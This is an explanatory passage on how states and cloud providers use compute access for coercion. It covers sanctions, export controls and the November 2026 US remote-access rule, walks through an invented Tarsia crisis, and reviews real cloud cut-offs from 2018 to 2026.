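# Compute as a means of coercion: cutting off cloud access and striking data centres

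## What compute is, where it sits and how it can be used for pressure

Compute is processing capacity, mainly specialised chips in data centres, that companies and governments use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) and to run other software. Much of it is used remotely. A ministry in one country may keep its records on machines in a second country that belong to a company from a third. The company, or the government whose laws bind it, can slow or end the ministry's service, and an enemy can destroy the machines. In 2026 data centres in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine came under physical attack.

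### From the chip to the cloud region

A data centre is a building, or a group of buildings, that holds computer servers together with the power supply and cooling they need. AI has made the largest ones enormous. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of 500 systems, the leading system in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 AI chips, its hardware cost $7 billion, and it needed 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households. By November 2026 the largest site in the world was a second one, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

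AI developers use these machines for two main kinds of work. Training builds a model by running thousands of chips together for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts its training data well. Inference runs the finished model to answer users' requests. Developers also use compute for experiments, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) treats as a separate category, research. As targets for pressure, training and inference differ mostly in timing, because a country that loses inference capacity loses a working service the same day, while the loss of training capacity leaves it with a worse model the next year.

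Few organisations own machines on this scale, and many rent them instead. *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025) describes cloud computing as moving storage and processing from organisations' own server rooms to a provider's very large data centres. The provider spreads the cost of the hardware over many customers. The biggest providers, known as hyperscalers, are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google in the United States and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent in China.

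A hyperscaler sells access to its data centres by cloud region, a group of data centres in one area that customers see as a single location, usually named after a nearby city such as Warsaw or Doha. Each region is divided into availability zones, and each zone has roughly one to three large data centres with their own power, cooling and network equipment. Providers separate the zones so that a fire or a power failure in one does not stop the others. A customer that pays to keep copies of its systems in two zones can keep operating if one fails.

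Customers use a provider's hardware only through the control plane, the software with which the provider grants, limits and withdraws access. The provider can suspend an account from another continent, so two governments have some power over most foreign data centres: the home state, whose law governs the provider, and the host state, where the building stands.

### Who holds the machines

Estimates of national shares of AI compute differ in what they cover, but all of them put the United States far ahead. Epoch AI used customs records and production data to trace where AI chips ended up, and reported in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, with data up to 2025, put the United States at about 75% of the total performance in its sample and China at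 about 15%. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) put the two countries' combined share of the computing power behind the most advanced AI systems at about 90%.

The Chinese figure is less certain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit.) Chinese firms also rent compute, and ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026 about a fifth of China's compute came from remote access, much of it to data centres in Southeast Asia. Foreign owners can cut off access to rented chips, but not to chips already smuggled into China.

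Ownership is as concentrated as location. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. This is a good but inexact estimate, because it converts different chips to a common unit using their top speed in one kind of arithmetic, and it misses some owners. The 71% also measures something different from the 72% above, since these five companies run machines in many countries besides their own.

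Cloud services in general are usually measured by revenue, which the market analysts at Synergy Research Group compile every quarter. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports Synergy's figures for July to September 2026. AWS had 26% of the world market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, which together make 61% of a market worth $167.7 billion in the quarter. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put the three at 63% a year earlier, so their joint share has fallen slightly while the market grew by more than half. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, lists SpaceX and the AI developer Anthropic among the firms moving up, both new to the world's top ten. Both are also American, so a customer who moves to one of them from AWS still depends on a supplier based in the United States.

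European customers have little European cloud capacity to fall back on. Lehdonvirta and colleagues located every availability zone of the six big hyperscalers in October 2023. They found only zones run by American companies in Finland, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, and they judged Europe's emerging alternatives too small to compete.

### Coercion, punishment and denial

Coercion means changing a rival's choices, either by a threat or by limited harm with more held in reserve. It requires a demand, and the rival must believe that complying will end the pressure, because otherwise it has no reason to give way. Weakening a rival requires neither. A state that keeps advanced chips from an adversary for ten years may end up relatively stronger even if the adversary never changes its policies.

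A compute embargo is a state's policy of denying a rival chips, rented compute or both. It can be used to coerce the rival or to weaken it, and governments do not always make clear which they intend. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that rent more than a small cluster to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk assesses the rule by how many months of lead it gives the United States. The United States gains that lead whether or not Beijing concedes anything, so on this reading the rule is a way to weaken China. It would become coercive if Washington offered to lift it in return for a concession.

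Coercion works through punishment or denial. Punishment harms the rival until giving in looks better than holding out. Denial makes the rival's plan fail, or makes failure look so likely that there is no point in going on. Suppose a government is preparing an invasion, and both its banks and its army's planning staff rent foreign compute. Cutting off the banks would be punishment, because the public would suffer but the invasion could still go ahead. Cutting off the planning staff would be denial. The demand to call off the invasion is the same in both cases, but different people are affected and the government has different ways to resist. It can tell its citizens to endure the disruption to banking, but it has to find other machines for its planners.

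An accident gives some idea of what cutting off cloud access as punishment would involve. On 7 December 2021, banking apps, warehouses and robot vacuum cleaners in the eastern United States stopped working, and home security cameras lost their feeds. Lehdonvirta and colleagues trace the disruption to a brief outage at one AWS data centre in Virginia. They call a complete and lasting loss of cloud access very unlikely but potentially very disruptive. The outage is good evidence of how many services can depend on one site, but much weaker evidence of how a country would behave in the third month of a cut-off, when its companies would have had time to move whatever they could.

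### Hubs that can watch and hubs that can block

The most widely used account of how a state gains this kind of power is the theory of weaponized interdependence, which the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman published in 2019. The theory starts from the structure of networks, which consist of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them. Newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties, because their partners are there and because large intermediaries are cheaper to use. Over time, a few nodes become hubs that carry most of the traffic. Businesses build hubs to save money, not to give governments power, but every hub falls under some government's authority, and for historical reasons that government is very often the American one.

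A state with authority over a hub can read the information that passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people at the centre can observe everyone else. The state can also limit other parties' use of the hub or penalise them for using it, which is the chokepoint effect. Farrell and Newman's leading example is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to send each other payment instructions. American and European banks set it up in the 1970s to replace the telex. By 2016 about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries relied on it, so a bank without SWIFT had great trouble moving money abroad.

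Besides a well-placed hub, the state needs domestic institutions, meaning laws and agencies through which it can give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman use this condition to explain a difference they saw in 2019 between finance and the internet. In finance, the United States and its allies could both watch others and exclude them. On the internet, the United States could watch, but it had no legal means of demanding that other states be shut out.

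That part of the account is now dated. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed licences to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company had no quick way to tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everybody, including government users in allied countries. The American government now has an instrument for blocking this kind of service and has used it, although access to an AI model differs from internet traffic and a single directive is not a settled practice.

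Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who had founded the study of interdependence decades earlier, did not accept the theory's premise. They expected networks to develop several hubs and become less lopsided over time. Farrell and Newman answer that users are locked in, because a challenger has to offer a better service and also persuade a great many users to move together. They do limit their claim, which probably excludes goods that many suppliers sell without any shared network. This limit matters for comparisons with the oil embargo of 1973.

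### A second hub

In cloud computing a challenger did appear, and it was Chinese. Lehdonvirta and colleagues set out to discover what decides whether a third country ends up with American or Chinese infrastructure. In their census of October 2023 they counted 526 availability zones: 73 in the United States, 137 in mainland China and 316 spread over 37 other countries and territories. Of those 316, American providers owned 219 and Chinese providers 97. (Zones vary in size, so the count is a guide to geographical reach and says little about computing power.)

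They then estimated the odds that a given zone abroad was American, using each country's trade and security ties. A shift of one standard deviation in a country's imports towards the United States multiplied the odds by 1.46. An equal shift towards security cooperation with the United States multiplied them by 1.35, while one towards a history of military disputes with the United States cut them by about a third. Taiwan imports far more from China than from the United States, yet hosted only American zones. Malaysia and Thailand, which also import more from China, hosted only Chinese ones.

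The paper concludes that third countries are using a choice they did not have when there was only one hub. Past conflict with Washington or Beijing went with less attachment to that power's clouds, the opposite of what we would expect if the two had been pressing their clouds on adversaries as an extra means of control. Governments seem to avoid a hub whose owner they have reason to fear. With only 37 cases the statistics are fragile, and the individual effects lose significance once the model gives each country its own baseline. If the pattern is real, would-be coercers have the most cloud leverage over friends and trading partners, and the least over the states they would most like to coerce.

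The choice of supplier is also narrower for AI than for ordinary cloud services. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. A government can move its tax records to a Chinese provider, but it will struggle to find enough Chinese chips to train a large model.

Building on work by the political scientist Lars Gjesvik, Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that hyperscalers' data centres give power to the companies' home states, because the centres stand all over the world but very few companies own them. Undersea internet cables once had many owners but came ashore at only a handful of places, which gave power to the states that controlled those places. The US Cloud Act of 2018 can oblige an American provider to hand over data wherever it is stored, and scholars think China's National Intelligence Law has a similar reach. The host state can still refuse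 to let a foreign provider build.

An adversary can disrupt a country's access to compute in two ways. The first, discussed so far, is the cut-off, in which an order, a sanction or a company's decision ends a customer's access. Only a party with some authority over the provider or the site can do this. The second is the strike, a physical attack on the data centre, which requires no authority over the network. A state that owns no hub and cannot block anyone's account may still have weapons that can reach the building.

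## How access to a cloud is throttled or cut off

A government can usually get a foreign customer cut off from a cloud by issuing a legal measure, without going near the machines. The cloud provider then decides what the measure requires, identifies the target's accounts, and changes their permissions in the control plane. The customer is affected only once the permissions change, and how badly depends on what else it can run on. Any of these steps can go wrong, so a cut-off may have much less or much more effect than the government intended.

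### From the order to the provider

The United States has two main legal instruments for cutting off cloud access, sanctions and export controls (Chavez, 2026, *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*). Sanctions, mostly under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, allow the Treasury to name a person or organisation, which makes it illegal for American firms to keep doing business with them. Export controls, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allow the Commerce Department to bar the supply of American technology. Commerce can define the target by country, use or category of user, including nationality, without naming anyone. It can also revoke an export licence without notice.

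EU asset freezes can have a similar effect. Once the EU has put a company on a sanctions list, nobody under EU jurisdiction may make funds or "economic resources" available to it. Under European Commission guidance, services can count as economic resources, and Christakis (2025) points out in *When Governments Pull the Plug* that these can include email and cloud hosting. The ban also binds the European subsidiaries of foreign companies, including those of Microsoft and AWS. A provider can serve a listed company only if a licence or exception applies.

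Sometimes a restriction takes effect in practice when it has only been proposed. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed to bar American banks from holding correspondent accounts for the Swiss bank MBaer. Chavez reports that the next day the bank dropped its appeal against losing its Swiss licence and went into liquidation, and that the Treasury never finalised the measure. A legal instrument can fail at the outset if a court finds that the agency had no authority to issue it, or if it names a parent company but not the subsidiary that holds the cloud account.

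A provider's lawyers have to decide which accounts a sanctions list requires it to close. They have reason to go further than the law requires, because the provider is penalised for serving a sanctioned customer, while the customer suffers most of the harm from a mistaken suspension. A multinational also has trouble separating its European work from the rest, because staff in several countries support the same software. Christakis thinks the cleanest course for such a company can be to suspend the service everywhere, then look for a lawful way to restore it. That would explain why Microsoft briefly suspended services to the Indian oil company Nayara Energy in 2025, although no public record shows that the EU ordered it to.

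A provider can also delay complying with an order, interpret it narrowly or challenge it in court. Chavez argues that contracts and technical safeguards can slow a cut-off and make it harder to hide, but cannot stop it, because a sanctions order overrides any contract. Providers can also restrict service without an order. SpaceX limited Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite service with no instruction from Washington. A customer may not be able to tell whether the company or a government made the decision.

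### Finding the customer

Providers can tell a good deal about what an account does from records they already keep for billing and fraud detection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists chip-hours, chip types, network layout and power drawn among these records. In tests, software has used signals like these to identify AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. Each provider also sees only its own machines.

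It is harder to know who is behind the account. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes three common ways to hide: a shell company conceals the real owner, a virtual private network conceals the user's location, and spreading work over several data centres conceals the customer's size. Ownership rules are meant to deal with shell companies. Until September 2025, the Commerce Department's restrictions applied only to the companies named on its lists, not to their legally separate subsidiaries, according to Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025). Commerce's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), then extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed parties. *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (Lowenstein Sandler, 2025)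 explains that BIS suspended this change in November 2025 and that the wider restrictions are due to return on 10 November 2026. Even with the rule in force, a company in which the target holds 49% would have to be dealt with separately.

Resellers make it harder to cut off a single user. A reseller rents capacity from a provider and rents it out to its own customers, so the provider may see only one account for hundreds of users. If one of them is the target, the provider can either trust the reseller to remove that user or suspend the reseller, which cuts off the others as well.

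The American rule of November 2026 is meant to deal with intermediaries by making chip sellers ask about their customers' customers. A seller must obtain the foreign data centre's checks on its own customers, including whether anyone in China or another restricted country owns or controls those customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that if the data centre will not supply enough information, the rule presumes the seller knew of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt first. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule also covers a customer with no Chinese owner that trains advanced AI models for a Chinese company.

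All of this depends on businesses answering truthfully, even though they may lose money by doing so. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and a major customer of Nvidia, faces allegations that it helped to supply restricted chips to China. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in June 2026, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). It would help only where a provider already suspected misuse and chose to report it.

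Providers can also catch too many people, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its two models from everyone in June 2026.

### From the control plane to the customer

Once a provider has identified the right account, it can easily throttle or cut off access. Ansari rates suspending accounts and restricting a customer's allocation of chips as measures that providers already use widely. These measures don't affect machines that the customer owns or other companies' clouds, and a customer can move to a provider in a country with looser rules.

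The harm from a cutoff depends on how the customer prepared. A bank might resume service within a few days if it has a recent copy of its records at a second provider and its staff have practised the move. If it kept its backups in another region of the same provider, it could lose them along with the originals. An AI developer can resume an interrupted training run from the last saved version of the model if it stored that version elsewhere and can find enough chips.

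### Degrees of severity

The mildest way for a government or a provider to restrict access, well short of a cut-off, is to refuse new contracts. Chip suppliers can also do this. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia has indicated it will not sell to customers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. Refusal works slowly because it leaves existing contracts running, and Tan expects Chinese customers to use much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia under contracts of five to seven years.

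The next method is to lower a customer's quota, the most capacity the customer may use at one time. This forces the customer to choose which work to keep running. The November rule sets something like a legal quota, but for a group of customers combined. It applies when a foreign data centre gives companies from the restricted countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power. National Law Review converts this to 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 334 of the newer B200s. Tan reports that the Chinese company Tencent agreed in December 2025 to rent 15,000 B200s from a Japanese provider, about 45 times the threshold.

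Throttling slows a cloud service or reduces its capacity without shutting it off. The customer may not be able to tell it from congestion or a technical fault. That helps a government that wants to deny involvement, but it makes coercion harder, because a rival that thinks it has a network problem will try to fix the network rather than reconsider its policy. The United States set a precedent with GPS, deliberately degrading the civilian signal until 2000. In 2007 it committed to building future satellites without the ability to do so. No such commitment exists for clouds. Chavez argues that Washington should try throttling, or a supervised handover, before it cuts off an ally completely.

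Withholding updates and support also leaves the service running, but known security holes stay open and the customer has to fix anything that breaks alone. This can affect even organisations that rent nothing from an American cloud, since a European provider may depend on American software. The US government has sometimes spared users this harm while restricting a company in other ways. It let American users of the Russian security firm Kaspersky receive updates for a time after banning its products, and it licensed Huawei to keep existing networks running.

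Suspending an account stops the service, but the provider can restore it quickly if it has kept the data, which makes suspension more useful for bargaining. The most severe measure is to block the retrieval of data, because the customer then cannot rebuild elsewhere. A provider may do this unintentionally, because a suspended administrator cannot log in to download the data. If the provider later deletes dormant accounts on its usual schedule, the loss becomes permanent. A government that wants a milder cut-off therefore has to write time for retrieval into the order.

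### Who can act

Several parties have some hold over the same data centre, and they can do different things with it.

| Who acts | What it controls | Who feels the effect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Accounts, quotas, updates | Chosen customers in all its regions | Lost business and lawsuits |
| Home state | The provider, by sanctions and export controls | Chosen customers in all the provider's regions | Finding the right accounts |
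| Host state | The site, local staff, permits and imports | Users of that region | Singling out a customer without the provider's help |
| Chip supplier's state | Sales of chips and permission for some later uses | Data centres with those chips, whoever owns them | Running machines do not stop |
| Whoever controls power or cables | Electricity or network traffic | Everyone who depends on the connection | Harm to neutral users and its own citizens |

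The least familiar power belongs to the state that supplies the chips, which can restrict their use after they are sold. Suppose a Malaysian company bought American chips two years ago for its data centre in Malaysia and now wants to rent them to a Chinese developer, with no American company involved. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that this change of use can require US government permission if the rental exceeds the rule's threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this holds even if the present operator had no part in the original purchase. For such rentals, the rule also removes export law's usual exemption for foreign-made goods with only a small American component.

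Washington cannot switch the chips off. Engineers have designs for chips that would stop or slow down without a regularly renewed digital licence, but Ansari classes them as still needing research and cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread. For now, an operator that ignores the rule can keep computing, though it risks penalties and the loss of its next shipment.

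Host states are also starting, cautiously, to use their position. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The government would need this information before it could restrict anything. Hosts also face pressure from the Commerce Department, which has said that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and that it could respond with import restrictions.

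Cutting power or cables is much less selective. An electricity company can disconnect a building, but not one tenant's virtual machines inside it. Cutting the international cables separates a region from users abroad, but local customers may keep working if the software can run without contact with the provider's head office. AWS designed its European Sovereign Cloud to run without that contact.

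### Kill switches and compelled data

The power to cut off a service is different from the power to obtain data, but public debate often conflates them. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, said that nobody should have a "kill switch" over Europe's critical systems, and at the same press conference criticised the US Cloud Act. Chavez objects that the Cloud Act has nothing to do with cutting off services.

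A kill switch disables or degrades a system by withdrawing the access or updates it needs. Its legal basis is sanctions and export controls. The power to compel data, which Chavez calls the long arm, leaves the system running but makes the provider hand over what it holds. In criminal investigations, the legal basis for this power is the Cloud Act. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the US government can also require a provider to secretly help it monitor foreigners overseas. That authority lapsed in June 2026, but collection under existing certifications continues into 2027. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the kill switch is a chokepoint and the long arm is a panopticon.

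A customer notices a cut-off when it cannot log in, but it may never learn that a foreign government has obtained its data, because American law can forbid the provider to tell it. The two threats also require different defences. If only the customer holds the encryption keys, a provider ordered to hand over stored data can supply only encrypted files, although a service generally has to decrypt data to work on it. Encryption does not help a customer that cannot reach its account. A backup copy with a second provider does, but it also gives investigators another company from which to seek the data.

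A government that cuts a rival's companies off from its clouds can no longer watch them there. Tan counts this among the reasons for not cutting off Chinese customers, since American agencies may learn something about China's AI development from them. How much they learn is not public. Tan also thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centres in third countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily in the United States. If so, the agencies would lose less from a cut-off.

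### Why American law left rented chips alone

The 2018 export-control law covers exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, all of which involve an item changing place or hands. When a company in Shanghai rents time on a chip in Indonesia, the chip stays where it is. BIS advised that because a provider of computing capacity ships nothing to the user, the service falls outside its regulations, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts. Cloud companies had relied on that understanding for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

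Chinese companies could therefore still legally use chips they could not buy, by renting them in a third country or in the United States. Tan argues that BIS could have limited the foreign rentals by attaching conditions to its chip export licences, but chose not to. BIS had much less power over data centres at home, because a sale to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. Tan suggests that the restraint was partly deliberate, to protect American sales and to keep in reserve a strong measure that Washington could use only once. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have taken some limited steps, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

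The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of the foreign route. It covers customers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes, with no exception for data centres that American companies run abroad. Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Capacity used only for systems that recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, is exempt if the exporter reports it. BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, wording that WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

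Much remote use is still uncontrolled. The rule does not cover rentals below the threshold or customers from most of the world. It also does not apply to data centres inside the United States, as National Law Review notes. Tan had warned in May that restricting only foreign rentals would encourage Chinese companies to rent in America instead.

The rule's legal basis is also open to question. BIS now says its 2023 controls already covered Chinese companies that used more than half of a data centre's compute, and it has invited firms that broke those controls to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. WilmerHale notes that BIS had earlier asked Congress for new powers over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed them, and that Congress has not granted them. That history would help a data-centre operator that challenged the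 rule in court.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The *Remote Access Security Act* would grant those powers by adding remote access to the activities the 2018 law covers, alongside exports and transfers. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location, where the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Commerce could then write regulations, require licences and impose penalties for such access. It would have to keep two congressional committees informed but would not need their approval.

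If the bill passed, BIS would still have to issue regulations before anyone was cut off. The bill would give those regulations a much firmer basis and allow them to cover data centres on American soil. Its definition mentions neither China nor AI, and "foreign person" includes people in allied countries, so a future administration could use it to restrict an ally's access to rented American chips or other controlled technology. Tan notes that the authority alone could help Washington win concessions, since Washington could threaten restrictions without imposing them.

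The House passed the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced the Senate's version, which went to the Banking Committee. By mid-November 2026 the Senate had not passed it. In early December the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to put three other measures on chips and chipmaking equipment into the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (2026). If the Remote Access Security Act does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

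### An invented crisis

Suppose a country called Tarsia is gathering ships near an island, and its neighbour Varland demands that it withdraw them. Tarsia's defence ministry, its national payment system and a contractor that plans the navy's fuel deliveries all rent compute from a provider called Northline, in its cloud region at Port Sella, the only large one nearby. The contractor pays through a reseller. A third country, Merrow, wants to stay out of the dispute.

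In the first version, Varland is the home state. Northline is a Varland company, and Port Sella lies in Merrow. Varland sanctions the defence ministry and the contractor but not the payment system, so that it can still threaten to sanction that too. Northline stops taking new orders from Tarsia that evening. The next morning it suspends the ministry's accounts, which also cuts off the ministry's access to its backups in Northline regions on other continents.

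The contractor is harder to find. Northline can see only the reseller, which says it has no such customer. After three days Northline's lawyers lose patience and suspend the reseller, which cuts off the contractor's fuel plans but also the patient records of a hospital group in Merrow. Merrow protests and forbids Northline's local staff to help with the sanctions, but this has no effect because Northline changes the permissions from its head office. Varland then has Northline throttle the payment system and tells Tarsia's government why. If the ships turn round, Varland can lift the sanctions and Northline can restore most of the accounts within hours.

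With the two countries' roles reversed, Port Sella is in Varland and Northline is a Merrow company. Varland orders Northline's local subsidiary to suspend the same customers. The local staff may lack the permissions to do it, and Merrow's government tells head office to refuse. Varland can threaten fines or withdraw the region's operating permit. If Northline earns much of its income in Varland, it may give in, and the outcome at Port Sella will then be much the same as in the first version. If Northline refuses, it can move the defence ministry to its backup in another country. A congested network would slow the move, but the ministry's records would remain intact.

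Varland still controls the site. It can cut the power, but that would stop its own banks and hospitals as well as Tarsia's fuel planning. It can seize the machines, but it will be able to read little of the data if customers hold their own encryption keys. The home state could act against a single customer in every region Northline owns. Varland, as host, can shut one region to everybody, but it needs Northline's cooperation to do anything more selective.

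If Varland were neither the home nor the host country and only made the chips at Port Sella, it could demand a licence for rentals to Tarsia and threaten to withhold the next shipment. With a deadline like the one in the American rule, the fuel contractor could keep working for 90 days.

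## What happened when services were cut off, 2018 to 2026

No publicly known case matches the Tarsia scenario, in which a government cuts off a rival's cloud access during a military crisis and offers to restore it if the rival backs down. Most cut-offs since 2018 were side effects of sanctions, and a few were decisions companies made for their own reasons. The best-known cut-off, in June 2026, was an American security measure. These cases are still the best available evidence on how fast a cut-off works, whom it hurts and how long it lasts.

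| Case | Who acted, and on what ground | Speed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe's customers in Venezuela, 2019 | Adobe, under US sanctions | Three weeks' notice | US licence, service continued |
| Amsterdam Trade Bank, 2022 | Microsoft, Amazon and several banks, under US and UK sanctions | About two weeks | Bankruptcy |
| Russian companies, from 2022 | Providers by choice, later under EU and US bans | Over two years, in stages | Move to Russian clouds |
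| Prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, 2025 | Disputed, after US sanctions | Unclear | Prosecutor changed email provider |
| Nayara Energy, India, 2025 | Microsoft, after EU sanctions | Days | Restored within days |
| Israel's Unit 8200, 2025 | Microsoft, under its own terms of service | Seven weeks after a press report | Unit had already moved its data |
| Users of two Anthropic models, 2026 | Anthropic, under a US licensing directive | Four hours | Restrictions lifted after 18 days |

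An earlier case involved payment messages rather than computing. In November 2018 SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks while Washington was threatening to penalise foreign companies that dealt with Iran. SWIFT is Belgian, and the EU publicly regretted the decision, but the banks lost access anyway. Iran did not give way, and in 2019 it began to exceed the limits in its nuclear agreement. American sanctions were also cutting its oil exports at the time, so nobody can isolate the effect of losing SWIFT.

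### Suspensions under sanctions

In August 2019 President Trump signed an order that froze the property of Venezuela's government. On 7 October Adobe, which makes Photoshop, announced that it would close its customers' accounts in the country on 29 October to comply. Only Behance, its site where artists display their work, would remain available (Adobe statement, published in PetaPixel, 2019).

The order probably did not require this. It blocked the Venezuelan government and any organisation at least half owned by it. OFAC (2023), the US Treasury's sanctions office, says Americans may deal with the Venezuelan people as long as no blocked person is involved. Engadget (2019) reported a debate over whether Adobe had interpreted the order too broadly.

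Adobe then asked the US government for a licence to keep serving the whole country, and got it. BetaNews (2019) reported this on 28 October, a day before the deadline. These dates suggest that many customers never lost the software, although Christakis describes an immediate, countrywide loss. Adobe promised to restore lost services within a week and added 90 free days to subscriptions, so some customers did lose access. Business customers with enterprise licences kept access throughout. The main effect was three weeks of uncertainty for designers and photographers, few of whom had any influence over the government that Washington was trying to weaken. Some of them turned to pirated copies.

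A cut-off did far more damage at Amsterdam Trade Bank (ATB), a Dutch lender with 23,000 private account holders, owned mainly by Russia's Alfa Bank. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States put ATB itself on its sanctions list. *Russia sanctions impacting insolvencies* (Wessels, 2023) dates the listing to 6 April 2022, while *Solvent but bankrupt*, in the trade-finance magazine GTR, puts it in the middle of the month. Microsoft cut off the bank's email, and Amazon gave notice that it would withdraw cloud storage. Deutsche Bank, ING and UBS blocked ATB's accounts, and the supplier that connected it to the euro payment system also withdrew. An attempt to sell the bank failed on the evening of 21 April, and a court declared it bankrupt the next day, although it was still solvent.

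The finance minister wrote to parliament that day that the bankruptcy was a direct result of several jurisdictions' sanctions (Dutch Ministry of Finance, *Brief van de Minister van Financiën*, 2022). It is unclear how much the technology companies contributed, and ATB would probably have failed even with working email. Other banks were already refusing payments from it, and its assets had fallen from €1.4 billion to €953 million since the start of the war, partly because customers withdrew their money.

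The loss of cloud access then made it harder to wind the bank up. The trustees needed ATB's records. Amazon co-operated quickly, but Microsoft argued that sanctions prevented it from handing over the records in its cloud. On 3 May an Amsterdam judge ordered Microsoft's Irish subsidiary to give the trustees access and preserve the data, with a penalty of €10 million a day for refusing, up to €100 million. The judge thought that access was unlikely to breach the sanctions, and that asking the authorities for an exemption, which would have taken months, was too slow for the bank's creditors.

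The people hurt were again not the ones the sanctions were meant to reach. ATB had 93 employees in the Netherlands and had publicly blamed Russia for the war. Sebastiaan Bennink, a sanctions lawyer in Amsterdam, told GTR that ATB's bankruptcy would do little harm to the Russian government.

In July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner in which the Russian oil company Rosneft holds 49.13%, because its exports brought Russia oil revenue. Microsoft responded within days by suspending Nayara's email, Teams meetings and other office software. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. India's government said it does not recognise unilateral sanctions.

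Microsoft restored all of Nayara's services shortly before a scheduled hearing. It said it was discussing the matter with the EU, but by September 2025 neither Microsoft nor the EU had published a licence, so outsiders could not tell whether the talks or the lawsuit had mattered more. Nayara's other problems continued after its email was restored. Shippers and insurers had backed away, and the company had reportedly cut its refining.

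The facts are least clear at the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, over the court's investigations of Americans and Israelis. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked Khan's email. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, replied that the company had never stopped or suspended services to the ICC. The report and the denial could both be true if Khan lost his own account while the court kept its service, but the public record doesn't show whether that happened.

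Khan moved to a Swiss email provider. Washington's sanctions on him came with a demand that the court drop its investigations, whereas the measures that affected Adobe's customers came with no demand. The court kept its arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister in force through 2025.

### Companies acting without an order

Microsoft withdrew some services from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, after press reports and without an order from any government. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that the unit was keeping a huge archive of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud, much of it in the Netherlands. Microsoft, whose terms forbid the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, began a review. On 25 September Smith announced that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and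 AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

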